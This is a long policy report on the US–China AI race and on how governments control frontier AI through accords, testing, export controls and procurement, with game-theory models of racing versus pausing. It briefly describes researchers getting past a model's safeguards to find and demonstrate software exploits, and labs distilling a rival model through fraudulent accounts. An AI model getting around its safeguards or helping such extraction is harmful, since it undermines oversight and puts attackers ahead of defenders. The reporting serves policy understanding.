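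The sceptical accounts are not fully independent of each other either. Transformer's article is based on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on both of his works. The article says that think tanks helped to shape the Biden administration's fear of losing a race to AGI, and discloses that Transformer's main funder gave those think tanks money.

The clearest Chinese statement of an ambition to build superintelligence came from a company, Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to it in September 2025. He described AGI as a certainty and only a starting point. He said AI would first learn from people, then act on its own to assist them, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years to AI and cloud infrastructure, and Wu said it would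 spend more. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, have also said they are pursuing AGI.

Wu sells cloud computing, so he has the same commercial interest in grand predictions as his American counterparts. His roadmap is not a government plan, but the American government does not run a superintelligence project either, and most people who describe the United States as racing mean its companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a sceptical passage that describes the existing AGI race as one among mainly American companies. If private ambition is enough to put the United States in a race, Alibaba's ambition is at least some evidence that China is in one too.

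A Chinese goal of building AGI would still matter less than an American one, because Chinese developers have far less money to pursue it. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, less than a sixth of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that training ever larger language models will produce AGI. Transformer cites Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Both argue that a true AGI would have to act in the physical world.

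Two other reports show that Beijing regards AI as a security matter. Reuters reported in 2025 that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The US-China commission wrote in its 2026 annual report that the People's Liberation Army was actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays CNBC. The army's search for chips is evidence of military competition but only weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, because an army can also want better chips for drones or for analysing intelligence.

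Public evidence suggests that China is competing hard to use AI and end its reliance on American chips, but that its government has not organised a race to superintelligence. A secret programme is possible, since the public plans of 1942 would have revealed nothing about the Manhattan Project. But a project at the frontier would need so many scarce chips that other Chinese developers would probably be left with noticeably fewer. China's government could also change its mind. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is already racing, so the mistaken belief that China is racing could become self-fulfilling.

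### How close are Chinese models?

China could in principle change course quickly if its developers were already near the frontier. Estimates of how far they are from it depend on the measure used, and none of the common figures compares the two countries as a whole.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. Because Chinese laboratories make many of the strongest open-weight models, people often cite such figures as the gap between China and the United States. But open-weight models can come from any country, and the comparison leaves out Chinese models with secret weights and any unreleased American models. If an American company tests a model internally for several months before release, the gap between the best American and Chinese systems may be much larger than the gap between released products.

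The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026. That estimate covers cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It helps in estimating how long defenders have before an ability becomes widely available. It gives little indication of how far behind the same models are at scientific research, and it does not measure how many copies of a model a country can run.

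China is further behind in computing power. According to UA.News, the US-China commission found that the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon still lag Nvidia, and that the gap in available computing power remains significant. Chinese companies have narrowed it somewhat by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia. The gap matters because a country that could run ten times as many copies of an equally good model would have more AI power.

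The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation. A laboratory that depended heavily on this method could follow closely behind but would find it hard to overtake, since distillation works best when someone else has a better model to copy. The committee has a political interest in this conclusion and placed part of its report in a classified annex. If the committee is right, a short lag is weaker evidence of China's ability to lead than it first appears.

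A small lag matters less to customers than price does. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the committee's findings that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, 60% of American usage in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's users shop around between models, so they are unlikely to be typical. Its figures also miss companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run Chinese models on their own computers. The company behind the coding tool Cursor built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Chinese developers can therefore do well in the contest to spread AI through the economy, even in the United States, while their models remain some months behind.

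### Why dependence worries other governments

Sovereign AI means AI capacity (chips, data centres and models) that a state can use without another state's permission. Very few countries have much of it. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes middle powers trying to build AI without being dominated by either the United States or China.

Clancy and Naugle use a feedback model to show how a country becomes dependent. As people use more AI, the country runs short of specialised chips, electricity, cooling water or skilled staff. The shortage prompts investment in new capacity, which allows use to grow again. But power stations and training programmes take years, and growth stalls if the new capacity arrives too late. The scarcest input limits the whole system, so a country with plenty of chips but too little electricity cannot use them all.

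A government can get past this limit by renting computing power abroad, licensing a foreign model or recruiting foreign engineers. This is a faster route to AI power, but it leaves the country vulnerable because somebody else can stop its growth. Clancy and Naugle, extending their comparison with air power, liken this to flying from borrowed airfields. They propose measuring sovereignty partly as the share of a country's AI computing that it controls itself. A country that uses 100 units of computing power and controls 20 of them has a sovereignty of 0.2 on this measure. If it rents another 100 units from an American company, its AI power doubles, but its sovereignty falls to 0.1.

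In the model, a rival can also attack any of these inputs through sanctions, hacking or force. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's drone attacks on data centres. Even a friendly supplier may withdraw access, as some foreign users of American models discovered in June 2026. The model is qualitative and does not estimate the strength of each effect, so a finance minister could not use it to calculate how much independence is worth buying. It does explain why a government might pay more than the market price for domestic computing capacity.

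Open-weight models partly protect states from losing access to foreign AI. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for an Austrian institute in cooperation with the country's defence ministry, argues that these models give second-tier states access to advanced AI because they tend to catch up with leading models within months. A foreign government cannot cut off a model that a state has already downloaded, but the state still needs chips to run it and depends on developers continuing to publish new models. Späth expects the future of this access to depend on whether companies can protect their leading models from cheaper imitation.

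### What other states are doing

The European Union wants computing capacity on its own territory. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. This includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A gigafactory in Europe would protect its users if a foreign cloud provider withdrew service. But the chips would still come largely from American designers, so it would not protect them against a ban on future chip sales.

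Britain has chosen a narrower approach and does not aim to match the American developers across the board. In June 2025 its government set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support domestic companies, and it plans to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Its AI Security Institute has also become good at testing other people's models, which gives Britain some knowledge of the most advanced systems without the cost of building them.

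The Gulf states offer money, land and cheap energy in return for access to American technology. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The same month, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, announced that it would buy an initial 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both countries would gain a great deal of computing power within their borders, but it is doubtful how much of it counts as sovereign, since the US government decides whether the chips may be exported and American companies will use much of the capacity.

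India has prioritised wide access to AI. In March 2024 its cabinet approved about 10,372 crore rupees (around $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing for start-ups and researchers and supports models that work in Indian languages. That is too little to pay for a sustained attempt to build frontier AI, but it could still help the economy if the gains from AI come mainly from broad use, as Jeffrey Ding's history of earlier technologies suggests.

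Every country in the race depends on Japan for chipmaking materials and equipment, and on South Korea for memory, since it makes most of the world's advanced memory chips. In November 2024 Japan's government promised more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of support for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea, with about 50,000 going to the government and the rest to companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. The South Korean government is also paying domestic teams to develop Korean models. Both countries rely on American chip designs, but the United States also relies on their factories, so it is less likely to cut them off suddenly than to cut off a country with nothing to withhold in return.

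Russia makes grand claims about the importance of AI but has some of the weakest means of developing it. In September 2017 President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. His government's revised AI strategy of February 2024 set a goal of at least one exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) of national supercomputing capacity by 2030. A single American machine, Frontier, passed that speed in 2022. Sanctions make it hard for Russia to buy advanced chips openly, and at this scale it has little prospect of training frontier models. It can still download foreign open-weight models and adapt them for its armed forces.

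## How do governments gain control over AI that companies build?

The US government owns none of the leading frontier models. It can ask the companies that own them for promises, test their models, buy or refuse to buy from them, restrict their exports, or compel them to act. It has been inconsistent about which of these it uses. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licences for releasing AI models. Ten days later his Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models.

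### Voluntary agreements

A promise is the weakest of these instruments. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's term for AI of any kind. Crowell & Moring describe a single page that commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems
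- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any faults
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

The accord is not based on any statute, and it says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". President Biden obtained similar promises from AI companies in 2023. Many developers already had safety teams, so the outside audits are probably the most substantial addition. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, and a voluntary accord does not exempt the companies from competition law.

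Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to the Hindustan Times, its reported charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

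The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The White House has released little about the Force's work. Under its reported charter, the Force is to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, which would go beyond voluntary promises. It is also to consider the harm that too much regulation could do. Democrats in Congress have objected that a task force is no substitute for enforceable rules.

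The Force's first visible offshoot is a task force that the Justice Department announced on 5 November. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force will also recommend enforcement priorities and advise on legislation.

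### Testing before release

Governments learn more about a model by testing it than by reading its developer's promises. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does most of this testing for the US government. In spring 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would hide.

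CAISI has no power to demand a model or stop a release. It also has no permanent basis in law, because Congress has not passed any of the draft bills that would give it one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It is also exposed to politics. The administration pushed out one director after four days. He was a former Anthropic researcher who had given up his shares in the company to take the job.

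Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, brought the intelligence agencies into testing. The text published by the White House sets out a procedure:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
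3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get the model early, so that they can repair their systems before attackers have similar tools.

Every step that involves a company is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) notes that a draft in May would have allowed 90 days of access, and that some in the industry wanted 14. Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump put off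 signing that draft, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the administration disclosed neither the tests nor the date when companies would start using them. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release the framework. They accepted that parts might have to stay secret, but argued that showing it only to the largest companies would favour them over smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress could not write good law without seeing it.

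Voluntary testing has already affected who can use a model. In June OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A company that depends on the government's goodwill for contracts, permits and export approvals may find such a request hard to refuse.

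### Procurement

A government can also use its position as a customer by writing conditions into contracts, rewarding companies that accept them and dropping those that do not. This requires no new law, since any buyer may choose its suppliers. However, American procurement statutes and the Constitution limit how a federal agency may exclude a supplier.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. In February 2026, after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The dispute also led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The agency that runs government-wide purchasing removed Anthropic from its lists, then restored it after a federal judge blocked Trump's directive in March (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).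 By May the Pentagon had agreed with eight other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems.

The money at stake is small for the largest developers. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, over 200 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. The indirect effects could be larger. Harris and Cho cite early reports that some defence contractors stopped using Anthropic's models, while others waited to see how the conflict ended. But the publicity also helped Anthropic, whose Claude app became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's directive. Procurement therefore gives the government strong control over the AI used on its own networks, but much less over what a company sells to other customers.

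### Export controls on chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence for exporting sensitive technology and refuse to grant one. The department's rules also cover many goods made in other countries with American equipment or designs, so they bind the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips.

The October 2022 controls are meant to slow China in two ways. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy the best chips must train on more of the weaker ones, which costs more, uses more electricity and takes more engineering. And a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy advanced manufacturing equipment will struggle to produce replacements. Nvidia kept its H800 within the first limits by making it exchange data with other chips more slowly, while leaving it almost as fast at calculation as its best chip. Commerce restricted the H800 too in October 2023, and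 Nvidia designed another weaker chip, the H20.

In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a broader Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports country by country and controlled the weights of the most advanced models. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, roughly six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The formal rule of January 2026 required testing in the United States, barred military users and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

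Few chips reached China at first. Nvidia told investors in late February 2026 that the US government had approved small quantities, but that it had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether China would allow the imports. Chinese officials had been discouraging purchases to keep customers for China's own chipmakers.

People who think the controls work point to the gap in computing power, which the US-China commission still considered significant in 2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. They also argue that the effects grow over time, because Chinese companies began with stockpiles and legally bought chips, which fall further behind with each new generation of American chips.

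Critics answer that Chinese models trail by only months and that the shortage pushed Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently. Smuggling and the rental of chips abroad also weaken the controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Critics also say the controls guarantee Huawei a home market it would otherwise have to win from Nvidia.

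Much of this disagreement arises because people are measuring different things. The controls have not kept China from building good models, but they seem to limit how many copies of those models it can run and how many large experiments its researchers can run. The limit on experiments will matter more if AI does more of the work of AI research. Selling China large numbers of H200s would directly loosen that limit.

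### Distillation

Chip controls are less effective if a laboratory can gain a rival model's abilities by training on its answers, a technique called distillation, without paying for the experiments that produced those abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

The detailed evidence for this accusation, and for the House Homeland Security Committee's wider one, comes mostly from the American companies, which can see their own logs and have a commercial interest in stricter rules. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of a model's ability came from distillation, because all large developers train on an internet now full of AI-written text. Developers commonly distil their own models to make smaller ones, and distilling a competitor's model is more clearly a breach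 of the terms of service than a crime. Companies can block suspicious accounts and limit how much of a model's reasoning users see. But a patient customer can always learn something from a model that anyone can rent, which gives governments a reason to control access to the model itself.

### Export controls on models: the June 2026 case

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted because of its use in finding software flaws. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that the researchers used the model to identify flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit them.

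At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, since none can make safeguards impossible to bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a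 fair and transparent process.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the ability that worried officials was unique to these models, whether Commerce had tested others by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. In the last days of June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. On 30 June it fully lifted the order, which had been in force for 18 days.

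Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government access to models before release, along with computing power for joint research. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that it did not define what would trigger this or offer Anthropic a hearing first.

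The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop particular chip sales to China. It had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

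The ban's legality depends on whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and Lawfare considered the framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. A user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a user extract the technology anyway. The essay counters that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not count sharing that program as this kind of export. In addition, the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries such as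 China and Russia, so it fits poorly with a ban that applies to people such as a Canadian accountant.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a shipment of numbered chips. The speed of the June shutdown showed that the paper underrates Washington's power over a model on a company's own servers. But the paper is right about open-weight models, because a government cannot recall weights once they are published. Export controls therefore give a government the most control over companies that keep their weights secret and very little over those that publish them, including most of the leading Chinese developers.

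The case also weakens the promise in Executive Order 14409 that testing would remain voluntary. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, but the Commerce Department found that authority in an older law. A developer deciding whether to show the government its next model now knows that officials may require a licence if they are unhappy with it.

### Compulsion and public ownership

Beyond licensing, the main American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, decide how scarce materials are used and demand information from industry. Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. The act does not obviously let a president take a company's model weights or order its researchers to work for the state. The Supreme Court ruled in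 1952 that President Truman needed authority from Congress to seize the country's steel mills, which he had done to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Nationalising an AI company would probably need a new statute, and the constitution would require compensation, which could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

A state could run an AI project without owning the companies involved. Aschenbrenner, who expected a state-run project by 2027 or 2028, imagined the laboratories joining more or less voluntarily, with the government as their main partner and a few hundred researchers working at a secure site. In such a project, the state would use contracts or its priority powers to pool the chips now divided among competitors. It would impose military secrecy, with security clearances and limits on publication and travel. It would also require the companies to supply staff, data centres and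 software under government direction.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that if the United States spent the same share of its economy on AI as it did on the Apollo programme at its peak, about 0.8% or $244 billion a year, it could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, and Epoch had earlier thought private developers might reach this size around 2030. The run would need more than seven gigawatts of electricity. The estimate covers only computing, not how capable the resulting model would be or whether a government could organise the work well.

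Supporters of a single national project think that only a state can protect the weights from foreign spies, and that a single project could pause for safety tests without fear of being overtaken by a domestic competitor. They also object in principle to private executives controlling a technology that might decide the balance of power. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought concluded that merging the Western projects would probably be a mistake, because it would remove the checks that rival companies place on each other, and an openly national project might push China to start its own. Researchers could also leave, and secrecy would keep useful models from businesses and hospitals.

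The case for pooling chips has weakened since Epoch wrote, because the largest technology companies now invest sums on this scale themselves. Security is a better argument, but a government could require stronger protection of model weights by law or contract and leave the companies privately owned. The ability to pause is the hardest benefit to get by other means, but it is much less useful if a foreign rival is close behind.

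### How China directs its companies

The Chinese government has more ways to put pressure on companies, and courts restrain it less. Since August 2023, developers of most public chatbots in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before release. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. Large private companies have Communist Party committees, and in 2021 state investors took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. Officials can also act without citing a specific law. In November 2020 they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder criticised regulators.

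These powers make it easier for China to draft its companies if it ever wants a state-run project, but they are less useful for producing technology that does not yet exist. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia's for training after repeated failures. Founders who fear heavy pressure from the state may also invest less or move abroad. Beijing has let its AI companies compete and publish their models, although it could have ordered otherwise.

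## Does racing serve a state's own interest?

The first state to build superintelligence might gain great power, but a state that hurries is more likely to lose control of what it builds, and that loss of control would harm its rivals too. At most one state can win the race, and Rendall and colleagues point out that it may not be the United States.

Each state's best choice depends on what the other does, so researchers analyse the race using game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions. They look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. In their models, racing generally serves a state's interest unless the state thinks losing control of AI would be considerably worse than defeat. A state that thinks so does better to hold back, though usually only if its rival does too.

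### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

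A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on the enmity between them. At enmity 0 it does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With µ set at 2, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
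| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher µ always reduces the risk of disaster here, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. More enmity raises the risk. More teams also raise it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Nobody has measured µ or enmity for real AI developers, so the percentages show only whether each factor raises or lowers the risk.

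### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Less intuitively, information about capabilities can lead teams to take more risk. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, because it will probably lose otherwise. When two teams can see that they are close, the follower can overtake by giving up a little safety, so the leader gives some up to stay in front. At enmity 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

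This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and defines a race as decisive if a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. When a race is not decisive, states gain little by cutting corners on safety and mostly avoid doing so.

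They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In one of their simulations, with enmity at 0.9, this happens above a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, openness is safer on balance, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less hard. In both models, states would be at least as safe if they did not know even their own capabilities, but a government can hardly choose not to know its own.

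Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. Before Sputnik's launch in October 1957, the United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority. The launch showed how close the race was, so he pushed the American programme forward, and it put up a satellite four months later. In the missile race, by contrast, secrecy led the United States to build quickly, because Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases make the mechanism plausible but are weak evidence for it, because the researchers picked them as illustrations and they mostly show states spending more and moving faster, not taking fewer precautions.

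The early history of the atomic bomb suggests how a race becomes more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to finish first. AI may be between these stages. Developers can predict that more compute will improve a model, but nobody knows how much improvement superintelligence would require.

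AI also fits a more dangerous version of the model, in which the loser builds the technology too. Trailing AI developers usually release models comparable to the leader's within months, so the race is unlikely to stop when one developer succeeds. When both states build the technology, each state's precautions protect it less, because it is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so both take fewer precautions.

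*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, finds that a trailing state that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. This gives the leader a reason to avoid looking like a mortal enemy.

### When self-interest favours a pause

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a bitter rival's victory. Many people would disagree, since a country can recover from defeat but not from human extinction. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the cost of losing control exceed the cost of defeat by any amount. Two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. The result depends on five quantities:

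- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, on the same scale. Both states pay it, whoever is at fault.
- s is the chance that a state which races and wins stays safe. The paper sets it at 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses and wins is always safe.
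- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a state's own efforts determine who wins, so it works as the inverse of decisiveness.
- B = (1 − s)/σ is the boost a state gets from racing while its rival pauses.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, so that each has a 1/2 chance of winning if they make the same choice. A state should match its rival's pause if

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B))/2 − 1

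and it should pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1)/2 − 1

Now suppose W is 1, s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, so B is 1.5. If one state pauses, a second can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 82% by racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. By the first formula, racing serves the second state's interest unless C is at least about 1.6.

The second threshold is much higher, at about 8.9, because pausing alone achieves little. The state that pauses cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 18%. Its rival wins the other 82% of the time and is no more careful than before, so the overall chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%.

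If C is below 1.6, both states race, and if it is above 8.9, both pause. Between those values, each state does best to copy the other, so a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. Since defeat is worth 0 and victory 1 in this example, a government with a C of 1.6 thinks losing control is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the difference between victory and defeat. A government that would accept a rival's dominance to avoid even a modest risk of extinction has a much higher C.

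The thresholds move when the assumptions change:

| Assumptions | Match a rival's pause if C is at least | Pause alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Lower risk from racing (5%) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

More uncertainty makes pausing easier because racing changes the odds less. With σ at 0.2, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 68% of the time instead of 82%. Pausing is also easier when the winner's advantage is smaller, and governments can reduce that advantage by sharing the benefits of AI with whoever comes second. *The IAEA Solution* proposes one such bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

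The last row is less obvious because the two thresholds move in opposite directions. At a 5% risk, a state has less to fear from racing, so it needs a stronger reason to match a rival's pause. But the model ties speed to risk, so a rival that takes smaller risks also gains less speed, and a state loses less by pausing alone.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues name four situations, which they call worlds. Three of them correspond to the ranges in the example:

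- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, both outcomes are stable, and the states need confidence in each other to reach the better one.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion can occur only when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, with the other numbers as in the first example. The laggard raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33% by racing while the leader pauses. If C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe more than defeat. The laggard still prefers to race in this range, and pauses only if C is above about 3.7.

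A large lead therefore makes it easier for the leader to be careful, but it can make the other side more reckless. If the United States is well ahead, its lead supports both the argument that it has room to slow down and the objection that China might use the opportunity to catch up.

### How far the pause model can be trusted

The model leaves out much of what governments would have to consider. It has only two players, although adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. It treats each country as a single decision-maker, which ignores domestic pressures such as an American president's need to win elections. Each state moves once, so it cannot pause for six months, watch its rival and reconsider. The paper lists these limits.

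Its "pause" also differs from a ban. In the equations, somebody still builds superintelligence after both states pause, and does so without any risk, which is closer to a slower, perfectly careful race than to a moratorium. During a real moratorium nobody would win, which might suit the laggard better than the leader, and some risk would probably remain when work resumed.

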